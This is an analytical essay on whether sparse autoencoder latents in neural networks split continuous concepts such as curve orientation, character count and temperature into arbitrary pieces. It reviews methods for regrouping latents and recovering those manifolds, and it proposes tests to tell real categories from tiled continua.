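The image classifier InceptionV1 had already divided a continuous quantity, the orientation of curves, among its neurons before anyone trained an SAE on it. *Curve Detectors*, a 2020 study by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, describes ten neurons in one early layer that respond to curved lines. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves of a particular orientation and gradually less as the orientation changes. Together, the neurons tile the full circle of orientations.

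In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained an SAE on the part of this layer where the curve neurons are concentrated, with eight times as many latents as neurons. Gorton then tested the latents on artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations in the gaps between those of the neurons.

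Gorton describes the gap-filling latents as features that can't be seen by looking only at neurons, but they could also result from how the SAE is trained. A curve whose orientation falls between the orientations that activate two neurons most strongly activates both a little, so the activation vector lies between their directions. An SAE with spare latents can reduce its sparsity penalty by placing one there, as it can on any circle. Training SAEs of several sizes on this layer would help distinguish these explanations. If larger SAEs kept adding curve detectors at finer spacing, the spacing would come from the SAE. The very similar latents that Michaud and colleagues found in the same network are at most weak evidence of this.

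Another of Gorton's examples shows that an SAE's sparsity penalty can affect which concepts a network seems to represent. One neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations, probably because it serves two purposes. The SAE split it into two latents for single curves and one for the double curve. In further SAEs with higher sparsity penalties, the double-curve latent weakened and the other two grew stronger.

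Gorton calls the paper a very early report, illustrates its claims with examples and doesn't discuss manifolds. The paper is good evidence that SAE latents can tile orientation, but it can't show how many tiles the network needs.

### Whether the latents mark real groups

A separate latent for some range of a concept doesn't show that the network treats that range as a separate group. How the latent's strength changes is more informative. If the network had distinct states, a latent for one should switch off when the next begins. If the network represents a continuum and two latents share the space between their directions, one should fade as the other grows, as the latents for character counts and curve orientations do.

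Averaging could also produce this smooth rise and fall, though, because Gurnee and colleagues plotted each latent's mean strength at each count. A latent that was either on or off would have a smooth mean if it switched at slightly different counts in different texts. The strengths in individual texts would distinguish the two cases. At a count where the mean is half its maximum, a graded latent would mostly be at about half strength, while a switching latent would be at zero in half the texts and at full strength in the rest.

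For character counts, switching is the less likely explanation. Probes estimated the count with a typical error of about 5 characters, so the model's imprecision could blur a sharp boundary by roughly that much. The latents overlap by about twice that, 10 characters, and cover ranges of about 20.

Of the concepts discussed so far, character count and curve orientation are therefore the most likely to be continua that latents divide into pieces. Temperature is also plausible but has been tested less thoroughly. The weekdays are probably separate states in Llama, and if so, a latent for each day describes them correctly. The latents for years may reflect separate tokens.

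### Feature splitting and the number of latents

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones. For example, "mathematics" may split into "algebra" and "geometry". This is called feature splitting. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues argued that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning one correct list of basic features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) summarises that research as finding that many latents in larger SAEs are only more selective versions of latents in smaller ones, and that a sparse mixture of more basic "meta-latents" can often approximate a single latent.

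A continuous concept would split like this, because a circle of hues, for example, has no correct number of pieces. But discrete concepts split too. In Martin-Linares and Ling's example, a latent for punctuation marks splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Nothing lies between a comma and a question mark, so continuity can't be the cause here.

David Chanin and colleagues described a related problem, feature absorption, in 2024. A latent for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a latent for the word "short" also represents the word's first letter. Someone reading the general latent's label would not expect this exception.

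Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *C2R* that the sparsity penalty can cause both problems without any continuous structure. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and the remaining meaning of "short" along two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each direction incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 whenever "short" appears. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the activation equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, which lowers the penalty by 29 percent. A TopK SAE also benefits from this combined latent, because it uses one of its k allowed active latents instead of two.

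The combined latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the latent for "starts with S", the same as between neighbours when eight latents are evenly spaced around a circle. So we can't tell from similar latent directions whether an SAE has tiled a continuum or merged a general concept with a specific one.

Jin and colleagues propose an extra penalty on latents with similar directions. It treats each latent's strengths over a batch of inputs as a vector and adds up the lengths of these vectors. If one latent represents a concept with strength 1 in 100 inputs, its vector has length √100 = 10. If two latents each represent it in 50 of those inputs, each vector has length 7.07, for a total of 14.1. The usual penalty is 100 in both cases, so only the new one favors keeping the concept in one latent. The researchers report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality.

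This success doesn't show that hierarchies caused the splitting, because the new penalty should also reduce splitting caused by continuous structure. The penalty depends on the similarity between directions, so it should discourage an SAE from dividing a circle into eight overlapping pieces, but it would not affect four latents along perpendicular axes.

Patterns of joint activity among latents can also be ambiguous. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) studies SAEs trained on visual data and distinguishes hard absorption, in which a specific latent switches off the general one, from soft absorption, in which the general latent gradually weakens as the specific one strengthens. Both forms damaged the hierarchies tested. One latent also fades as another grows when an input moves between two neighbouring tiles of a continuum,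 so this pattern can resemble soft absorption.

The inputs that activate each latent can help to distinguish a hierarchy from a continuum. In a hierarchy, the inputs for "algebra" are a subset of the inputs for "mathematics". On a continuum, the ranges of neighbouring latents overlap at their edges without one containing the other, and the latents form a chain or a ring. A researcher can also compare SAEs of increasing size. If a concept has a few discrete subtypes, splitting into those subtypes should stop once each has its own latent. On a continuum, new latents could keep appearing at intermediate values and narrowing the ranges of their neighbours.

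Some of this evidence comes from the character-counting study, and it mostly contradicts the claim that the number is arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries (sets of latents) of different sizes had very similar ranges for the count, including the gradual widening. They therefore call the division "in some sense canonical" and conclude that the wasteful tiling Michaud and colleagues warned about doesn't occur here. They suggest that the start of the line gives the latents a natural anchor.

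An anchor could explain why the ranges are in the same places, but not why larger dictionaries don't add more ranges. An evenly covered segment has fixed ends, but k-means will cut it into as many pieces as the user requests. The model's imprecision may limit the number of ranges, since latents much narrower than 5 characters would have little to distinguish.

Some splitting did occur in this study, but the extra latents combined the character count with the line width rather than dividing the count more finely. Three latents covered roughly the same range, from 20 to 45 characters. One was active at all line widths, another was more active on long lines, and the third was more active near the end of the line.

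Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of two widths but report their main curve as an average, so it doesn't show whether the wider SAEs used more latents for the same temperature scale. Comparing the two widths would directly test whether the number of latents depends on SAE size in Llama.

### Boundaries that move between training runs

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this partly to continuous concepts, which SAEs can tile with features in many equally good ways.

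The researchers compared their SAEs using optimal transport, a method that finds the best overall matching between two sets of vectors. The decoder directions of different SAEs matched poorly. The activation strengths of their latents matched slightly better on random text, and matched well on inputs that varied only one concept. The researchers conclude that different SAEs capture similar manifold geometry even though their latents differ.

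This is weaker support for the continuous explanation than it may seem. Two SAEs that both reconstruct activations accurately have to preserve the distances between those activations, so they would show largely the same arrangement of any set of inputs, whether the weekdays form seven separate clusters or an unbroken ring. The SAEs also differed in design, width and sparsity, and those differences, rather than a free choice of boundaries, may explain the poor match between their directions.

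Latents can also differ between training runs when the underlying concepts are discrete. Suppose a model has 100,000 equally common discrete concepts and an SAE has room for only 50,000. If each training run finds a random half, two runs will share only about half their latents. Absorption could make the runs differ more, because one run might merge "starts with S" with "short" and another with "small".

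Martin-Linares and Ling tried to find latents that remain useful across training runs. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, kept those that mattered most to the model's predictions, and repeated the process for seven cycles, ending with a core of 197 latents. Because the selection favoured latents with a large effect on predictions, a correct latent for a rare word might never qualify, so the small core doesn't mean that all the other latents were arbitrary pieces of continua. The researchers also copied the selected encoder directions into the next cycle and froze them, so the cycles didn't rediscover the core independently.

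A better test would be to train perhaps 20 SAEs that differ only in their random initialization and record where each latent's range begins and ends along a known concept. If the model represents hue continuously, the boundaries should be scattered around the circle, while each SAE's group of latents still reconstructs every hue. For punctuation, the boundaries should always fall between the same marks, and the SAEs should differ only in which marks have their own latent.

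Boundaries that don't move between dictionaries would be harder to interpret, because on a scale with two ends, the ends can fix the boundaries' positions even if the concept is continuous, as they do for k-means on a segment. The count latents may be an example, since their ranges are similar across dictionaries but the activations seem to follow an unbroken curve. The stability of latents across dictionaries therefore doesn't prove whether a concept is discrete or continuous.

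### "Cold weather" and "extreme heat"

The two latents at the ends of Llama's temperature curve have the labels "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Goodfire presents them as an example of dilution, in which each label is accurate for its part of the curve but the labels don't describe the whole curve. Someone who found these labels in a list of tens of thousands would have no reason to think that they belong to one scale, with mild days in between.

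The pair could also be part of a compact solution. Even a perfectly efficient SAE uses two latents for a straight line centred on zero, one for each direction, and these would naturally be named "cold" and "hot". In that case, the cold latent should weaken steadily towards the middle of the scale, and the hot latent should become active beyond it. If the SAE has tiled the line instead, other latents should peak at moderate temperatures. Treating cold and heat as unrelated would be a mistake in either case, but only tiling would mean that the SAE had broken the scale into more pieces than it needed.

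The model may also represent cold and heat as separate topics. Texts about frostbite and icy roads differ from texts about drought and heatstroke in much more than temperature, and both labels mention effects. To check, one could vary only the number of degrees in a fixed sentence, and separately test sentences that mention frostbite but no temperature. If a latent represents a position on the scale, its activation should change with the number, whereas a topic latent should respond strongly to frostbite and perhaps weakly to the number.

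Labels are especially likely to hide a scale because they are usually based on the texts that activate a latent most strongly. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but couldn't tell from the example texts how the latents differed until they systematically varied the line length. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a replication with openly available models, also found latents whose strength rose and fell with position in the line, and reported that automatic labels often missed their role in counting.

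A vague label is still poor evidence that a concept is continuous, since a discrete latent with absorbed exceptions is hard to label too. Labels for discrete concepts can also hide relationships. For example, the labels "algebra" and "geometry" don't show that both are parts of mathematics. A continuous scale adds an order, and one can test whether the model relies on it. In the counting task it apparently does, because the attention heads compare the count with the line width by shifting the whole curve a fixed distance, and no such shift would exist for ten independent categories.

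### Steering with a single latent

People often use SAEs to steer a model by adding a latent's decoder direction to an activation. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is often ineffective or brittle because it pushes the activation off a curved manifold instead of moving it along the curve, but they didn't measure this for single latents.

The geometry makes the argument plausible. Suppose hue lies on a circle of radius 1, and the current hue is 90 degrees from the direction of the "orange" latent. Adding that direction with strength 1 turns the activation only halfway to orange and moves it to 1.41 times its normal distance from the centre. Getting within 10 degrees of orange takes a strength of about 5.7, which puts the activation almost six times as far out as normal. If the current hue is directly opposite orange, adding the direction with strength 1 moves the activation to the centre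 of the circle, where hue is undefined. Staying on the circle requires lowering the latents for the old hue while raising those for the new one.

Gurnee and colleagues made a coordinated change of this kind at two neighbouring tokens and in three early layers. They subtracted the average activation for the current character count and added the average for another count. This changed where the model broke the line, even when they limited the change to the curve's six dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues found that following the weekday, month, letter and age curves kept Llama's outputs more natural than moving in a straight line. Neither experiment compared these methods with steering by a single latent.

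A latent can also fail at steering when its concept is discrete. It may respond to something in the input that has little effect on the output. After absorption, its direction may mix a general concept with a specific word, so that adding it produces unwanted changes. Adding too much of any direction will also disrupt the model. Bhalla and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues in which simple baselines steered models better than SAEs did. A baseline that adds one fixed vector would move activations off a curved manifold just as a single latent does, so curvature can't fully explain the SAE's worse results where such a baseline steers better.

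An experiment could separate these causes by steering a continuous concept once with a single latent and once with all its latents adjusted together so that the activation stays on the curve. If curvature is the problem, the joint adjustment should work much better, and its advantage should grow with the distance between the starting value and the target. If the latents have little influence on the output, adjusting them together should help much less. Repeating the comparison with a discrete concept, at matched strengths, would show how much of the failure is unrelated to continuity.

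## Grouping latents and other ways to recover continuous structure

When an SAE divides a circle of hues among a dozen latents, the latents together still contain the circle. To recover it, an analyst has to find those twelve among tens of thousands, usually without knowing that a circle is there. One approach is to group latents that point in similar directions, and another is to group latents that are active together.

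### Grouping latents by direction

Engels and colleagues found their weekday and month circles by clustering latents instead of activations. Since the sparsity penalty tends to spread many latents around a circle, they reasoned that linking latents with similar directions should collect the whole ring. The method has three steps:

1. Measure the cosine similarity between decoder directions and group the latents that are similar.
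2. Take one group at a time, run many activations through the SAE with all other latents set to zero, and keep the decoded sums. Skip any activation for which the whole group is inactive.
3. Plot these sums along their main directions of variation and look for shapes, or score them with the separability and mixture indices.

In Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 latents to its two most similar latents, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a group, which gave about 2,700 groups. They inspected roughly 2,000 by eye and found the days and months again, but no other shape that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. For GPT-2, they used spectral clustering, which needs the number of groups in advance, and set that number to 1,000.

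The result depends on the similarity threshold. A threshold that is too low merges nearly all the latents into one group, and one that is too high leaves every latent in its own group. The weekday group appeared over a fairly wide range of thresholds in between.

A fixed threshold also works better for circles divided among more latents. A threshold of 0.5 would group seven evenly spaced latents, because neighbours have a cosine of 0.62, but it would separate five, because the cosine drops to 0.31. The method would also miss the efficient four-latent circle. It would miss a straight temperature scale with one latent for cold and one for hot too, because those latents point in opposite directions.

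The scores are only a rough guide to which groups deserve attention. When the researchers combined the two indices differently, the month circle in GPT-2 dropped from 28th place to 105th. They scored only two-dimensional views, so they could have overlooked shapes that need three or more dimensions. They say they don't know whether language models have few such features or their method misses them.

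Grouping can still find values that nobody thought to include. The Mistral weekday group had a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday, and the month group contained the seasons, with "winter" between December and January. Real text therefore produces points between the named days and months. But "weekend" is a common word, so it could be an eighth state rather than part of a continuous ring.

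### Grouping latents by joint activity

Bhalla and colleagues argue that direction is the wrong clue. Latents that capture a manifold compactly may be almost perpendicular, and latents for distant stretches of a tiled manifold needn't be similar either. They look at activity instead. Each latent gets a value sᵢ of +1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't, and a pairwise Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, describes the probability of each pattern:

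p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ), where the first sum runs over all pairs i < j

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the connection between latents i and j that remains after controlling for all the others. If it is positive, the two tend to be active together; if negative, they tend to exclude each other; if zero, they are independent given the rest. When latent j switches on and nothing else changes, the odds that latent i is active are multiplied by e^(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.5 therefore raises the odds about sevenfold, and a coupling of −0.5 cuts them to about a seventh.

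Accounting for the other latents helps remove indirect connections. Texts about snow might activate both a latent for cold and a latent for white, so counting how often they activate together would link the two. If the SAE also has a latent for snow, the model can explain the link through that latent and leave the coupling between cold and white near zero. Without a snow latent, the misleading link would remain.

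The researchers then apply Louvain community detection, an algorithm that divides a network into densely connected groups. They use the size of each coupling and ignore its sign, so that latents active on different parts of the same manifold can be grouped together, just like latents active at the same time. Finally, they check whether the strengths within each group vary mainly along a few directions, as they should if the group represents a low-dimensional manifold.

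Once there is a group of latents, the signs help to distinguish capture from shattering. Under dilution, the signs are mixed and, according to the researchers, there are no well-defined communities. The method is therefore weakest under the condition that they attribute to current SAEs.

The check for low dimension can also reject a correct group. Suppose seven latents divide a circle into equal arcs and only one is active at a time. Their decoded sum stays in a plane, but their activation strengths vary equally along six directions, so they don't look low-dimensional. Applying the check to the decoded sums would be safer.

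### The evidence for Ising grouping

To choose a measure of similarity between latents, Bhalla and colleagues compared five: the cosine between decoder directions, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, the correlation between activation strengths, pointwise mutual information (how much more often two latents are active together than chance predicts) and Ising couplings. They used labelled data to pick the top three latents for each of three concepts (colour, weekday and temperature). A good measure should give high similarity within each trio and low similarity between trios.

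Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the trios most clearly, while cosine and correlation failed to show them. The test was small, but nine latents can be divided into three trios in 280 ways, so the successes are unlikely to be luck. However, colours, weekdays and temperatures are easy to tell apart because they come from different kinds of sentence. Months, seasons and temperatures would be a harder set. The test also gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional probability, which is much simpler to calculate.

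Grouping latents by direction can still be useful, since it found circles in two other models. The two approaches fail in different situations, and Engels and colleagues had already suggested combining the similarity of latents' directions with the overlap between the inputs that activate them.

Bhalla and colleagues then ran the whole procedure on one SAE from Llama 3.1 8B. Temperature, colour and political bias, three of the nine concepts they had plotted from labelled prompts, each appeared as a separate group. The procedure also produced a group they hadn't looked for, which appears to represent how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. They present this as a demonstration that the method can generate hypotheses. One could test this hypothesis by writing sentences that describe gradually larger measurement errors and checking whether the activations move steadily along the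 proposed curve.

They also compared several ways of plotting a group, and got the clearest picture by projecting the original activations onto the space spanned by the group's decoder directions. This method uses the latents only to find that space, so the plot doesn't show the kinks and bulges that an SAE adds to a curve.

They themselves call this kind of recovery a workaround that is "possible but unreliable". Latents that respond to several things blur the pattern of joint activity, and the groups can be no better than the SAE's original division of the manifold.

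### Clustering a second time

Like k-means, Louvain community detection puts every latent in exactly one group and returns groups even when the network has none. It searches for groups that maximise modularity, which compares the number of links inside groups with the number expected if links were placed at random.

Suppose 25 latents tile a circle and each is linked equally to its two neighbours. If the network contains nothing else, modularity is highest when the ring is cut into five arcs of five latents, and no starting point for the cuts is better than another. So the second clustering can divide the circle as arbitrarily as the first. The ring would stay whole if the network had more than about 160 links in total, but a large network causes the opposite error. Two separate rings of ten latents, joined by a single accidental link, have higher modularity as one group when the network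 has more than about 220 links. The number of groups therefore depends on the rest of the network as well as on the latents in question.

Negative couplings between latents far apart on a ring would help group the ring's latents together, but they are hard to detect when the latents are rare. If two latents are independent and each is active on one token in a thousand, both will be active on only about one token in a million. Finding no co-activation in a sample of a million tokens is therefore almost no evidence that they exclude each other.

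A separate problem is that one latent can contribute to several manifolds. For example, a latent for the final digit 7 may help represent the year 1987, a price and a page number. Louvain assigns each latent to only one group, so the groups for the other manifolds are incomplete. Methods that allow overlapping groups would avoid this, but researchers would still have to choose how much overlap to allow.

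Grouping latents is still less arbitrary than grouping points on a circle. A trained SAE has a finite list of latents, and there can be a definite answer to whether two of them help represent the same concept. It is also easier to notice when a group has been wrongly split, because latents in the separate parts will be active together. An analyst can merge those parts and check whether the activations form one continuous shape.

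### Starting from a known concept

An analyst who already knows which concept to look for doesn't need to assemble it from latents. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces the Manifold Probe, which searches for a concept's curve directly. It assumes that each activation x is the sum of a contribution from the concept's value z and a contribution from everything else in the input, and that the two vary independently.

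An ordinary linear probe tries to predict z itself. The Manifold Probe also searches for functions of z that are easy to predict. It chooses a function f, a direction w and a constant b to minimise

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)²

plus penalties on the length of w and the roughness of f. Each f must have mean zero and variance one, and be uncorrelated with those already found. For a circle of hues, the first two functions would be the cosine and sine of the hue. A second regression finds the direction uₖ in which activations move as fₖ changes, and the estimated curve is

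u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Modell tried the probe on Llama 2 7B with the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and with 17,381 places in the United States, fitting it on half of each set and testing it on the other half. Most of the works' names don't contain their release dates, so digit tokens can't explain this curve, though they might explain the year latents in Llama 3.1.

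The probe found several predictable functions of the date besides the date itself. Modell then rotated the top five so that each was close to zero for as many dates as possible. The rotated functions roughly separated the decades, and similar functions of location picked out many US states. The decades are weak evidence of separate categories. Rotating functions to concentrate each one in one place tends to turn smooth waves into a row of bumps, and five bumps across 70 years will be about as wide as decades however the model represents dates. The states are more interesting because their borders are irregular. One could check whether activations differ more between two towns on opposite sides of a border than between two equally distant towns within one state.

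To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell added 100 times the curve's point for a target year to the activation at the end of a title, and measured how often the model then gave a release date within two years of the target. This worked to some extent in the first half of the model, though the best layer and the success rate depended on the years involved. It barely affected whether the model answered with a year, except for targets in the 1950s. If the curve has the scale that Modell's formulas give it, adding 100 times a point pushes activations far beyond the curve. The experiment would then show that directions from the curve's centre matter, but not that the model uses positions on the curve.

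The independence assumption is also doubtful for release dates. Musical styles change over time, so what the probe finds for year may partly be the representation of genre. Because the probe penalises roughness, it fits a smooth curve wherever the data allow one. Even where the curve changes steeply between two values, it can't show that the gap between them is empty.

Supervised multidimensional scaling, the method of Tiblias and colleagues, also needs labelled values but lets separate categories compete with continuous shapes. For each candidate shape, the analyst specifies the ideal distance d between any two values. On a circle of months, January is close to February and far from July, whereas in the "cluster" shape all months are equally far apart. The method then finds the linear map W that minimises

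Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

where yᵢ is the label of activation xᵢ. The other candidates include straight lines, semicircles and their logarithmic versions. A score called stress measures how far distances between held-out activations depart from the ideal, and the shape with the lowest stress fits best.

Tiblias and colleagues warn that the scores are often close, so they repeat the comparison across many splits of the data and prefer a shape only if its score differs significantly from that of every alternative. The scores may be close because an activation has thousands of dimensions, so a linear map can usually send the averages for seven days to any seven points, in a circle or in a line. New prompts about the same seven days will then fit either shape fairly well. Leaving out whole values is a harder test. If a map fitted without Thursday still puts it between Wednesday and Friday,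 the order comes from the model.

The comparison is also somewhat biased against clusters. The maps had three output dimensions, which can hold at most four equally distant points, and seven such points need six dimensions. The researchers report similar results with more dimensions, which makes this less of a concern. A better fit for the circle still wouldn't rule out separate states, because seven isolated points arranged in a ring have the same distances between them as seven points on a continuous circle.

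They also found that the shape could change with the question at the end of the prompt, even when the preceding text was the same. Whether a model represents a concept as continuous may therefore depend on the task and the position in the text, so an analyst should specify both along with the concept.

### Quadratic latents and local regions

Bilinear autoencoders can look for curved structure without labels. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replace each linear latent with a product of two weighted sums, (l·x)(r·x). Their autoencoder reconstructs all pairwise products of the entries of x instead of x itself.

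This allows latents to combine in ways that ordinary ones can't. If v₁ and v₂ span the plane of a circle centred on zero, then

(v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)²

has the same value at every hue, so a single combined latent can respond to the whole circle. The plane can be read from the weights alone, without running any inputs, and projecting activations onto it then shows where each input lies. In this way the researchers found an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year, and also groups that looked linear, such as one for subordinating conjunctions. The method can therefore display both curves and clusters.

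In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) build such combinations into the autoencoder, so that each latent is a weighted sum of a few squares. They offer this as an answer to Bhalla and colleagues' call for methods that treat geometric objects as basic units. They report that combined latents reduced reconstruction error in language models, and that autoencoders with different designs recovered the same space even though their individual latents differed. That agreement is encouraging because individual SAE latents often don't match between runs.

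Squaring discards the sign, so the method cannot distinguish x from −x. On a temperature scale centred on zero, it could confuse equally extreme heat and cold. A single product also responds to a cone-shaped region, so a bilinear autoencoder could still split a circle among several latents. The most striking plots in the 2026 paper are hand-picked, although an appendix includes random examples.

A mixture of factor analysers covers a curved shape with flat patches. Each patch has a centre μ, a few local directions Λ and a noise term ε, and a point in that patch is

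x = μ + Λt + ε

where t is the point's position within the patch. The mixture gives each point a probability of belonging to each patch. It is a probabilistic relative of local PCA.

When several concepts vary independently, the mixture, like k-means, needs a separate patch for every combination of their values. Bhalla and colleagues trained a model they call MFA, probably a mixture of this kind, to compare it with their SAEs. It explained about 55 percent of the variance, far less than the SAEs in their main analysis did.

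| Method | Must the analyst name the concept? | Does it presuppose continuity? |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping latents by direction or activity | No | No, but it presupposes that each latent belongs to one group |
| Manifold Probe | Yes, with a value for every input | Largely, through the penalty on roughness |
| Supervised multidimensional scaling | Yes, with a value for every input | No, since "cluster" is one of the candidates |
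| Bilinear autoencoder | No | No, but it presupposes quadratic shapes |
| Mixture of factor analysers | No | Within each patch, but not between patches |

### Checks for a list of clusters or latents

An analyst who already has a list of clusters or latents can test it with the following checks, ordered roughly from least to most effort. The first three are probably enough if the list only has to serve as an index or a summary.

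1. Look at which values the inputs contain, and add intermediate ones before interpreting any gap.
2. Subtract the effect of context where possible, then measure the gaps. Divide the distance between two neighbouring centroids by the standard deviation of their points along the line that joins them. Pieces of an evenly filled line give about 3.5, however many pieces there are, and the two halves of a Gaussian cloud give about 2.6. Much larger values suggest a real gap, as with the weekday clusters in Llama after the subtraction. A null-hypothesis test can make this more formal, provided the reference data follow a curve and don't just fill a box.
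3. Change the number of clusters or latents, and the random start. Pieces that keep multiplying or shifting probably come from the method. Pieces that stay put may still be cuts in a continuum with fixed ends.
4. Search for related latents by direction and by joint activity, since each finds groups that the other misses. Then plot the original activations in the space that the group spans.
5. Leave out some values of the concept, fit a shape to the rest, and see whether the missing values land where the shape predicts. Include "separate categories" among the candidate shapes.
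6. Move an activation along the proposed curve in equal steps, starting in an early layer, and measure how much the output changes at each step. Plateaus with steep rises between them suggest separate states, as on the weekday ring. Also check that natural text produces the points in between.
7. Repeat the intervention in many contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed single latents from Gemma 2 2B across many prompts and found that a latent's effects on the output seldom lay along one shared direction. Even latents tied to stable facts, such as which country a city is in, usually had effects in several directions. One successful steering example is therefore weak evidence for a latent or a group. Hoang and colleagues also compared each result with the SAE's full reconstruction, not with the original activation,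 so that the SAE's own errors wouldn't count as effects of the latent.
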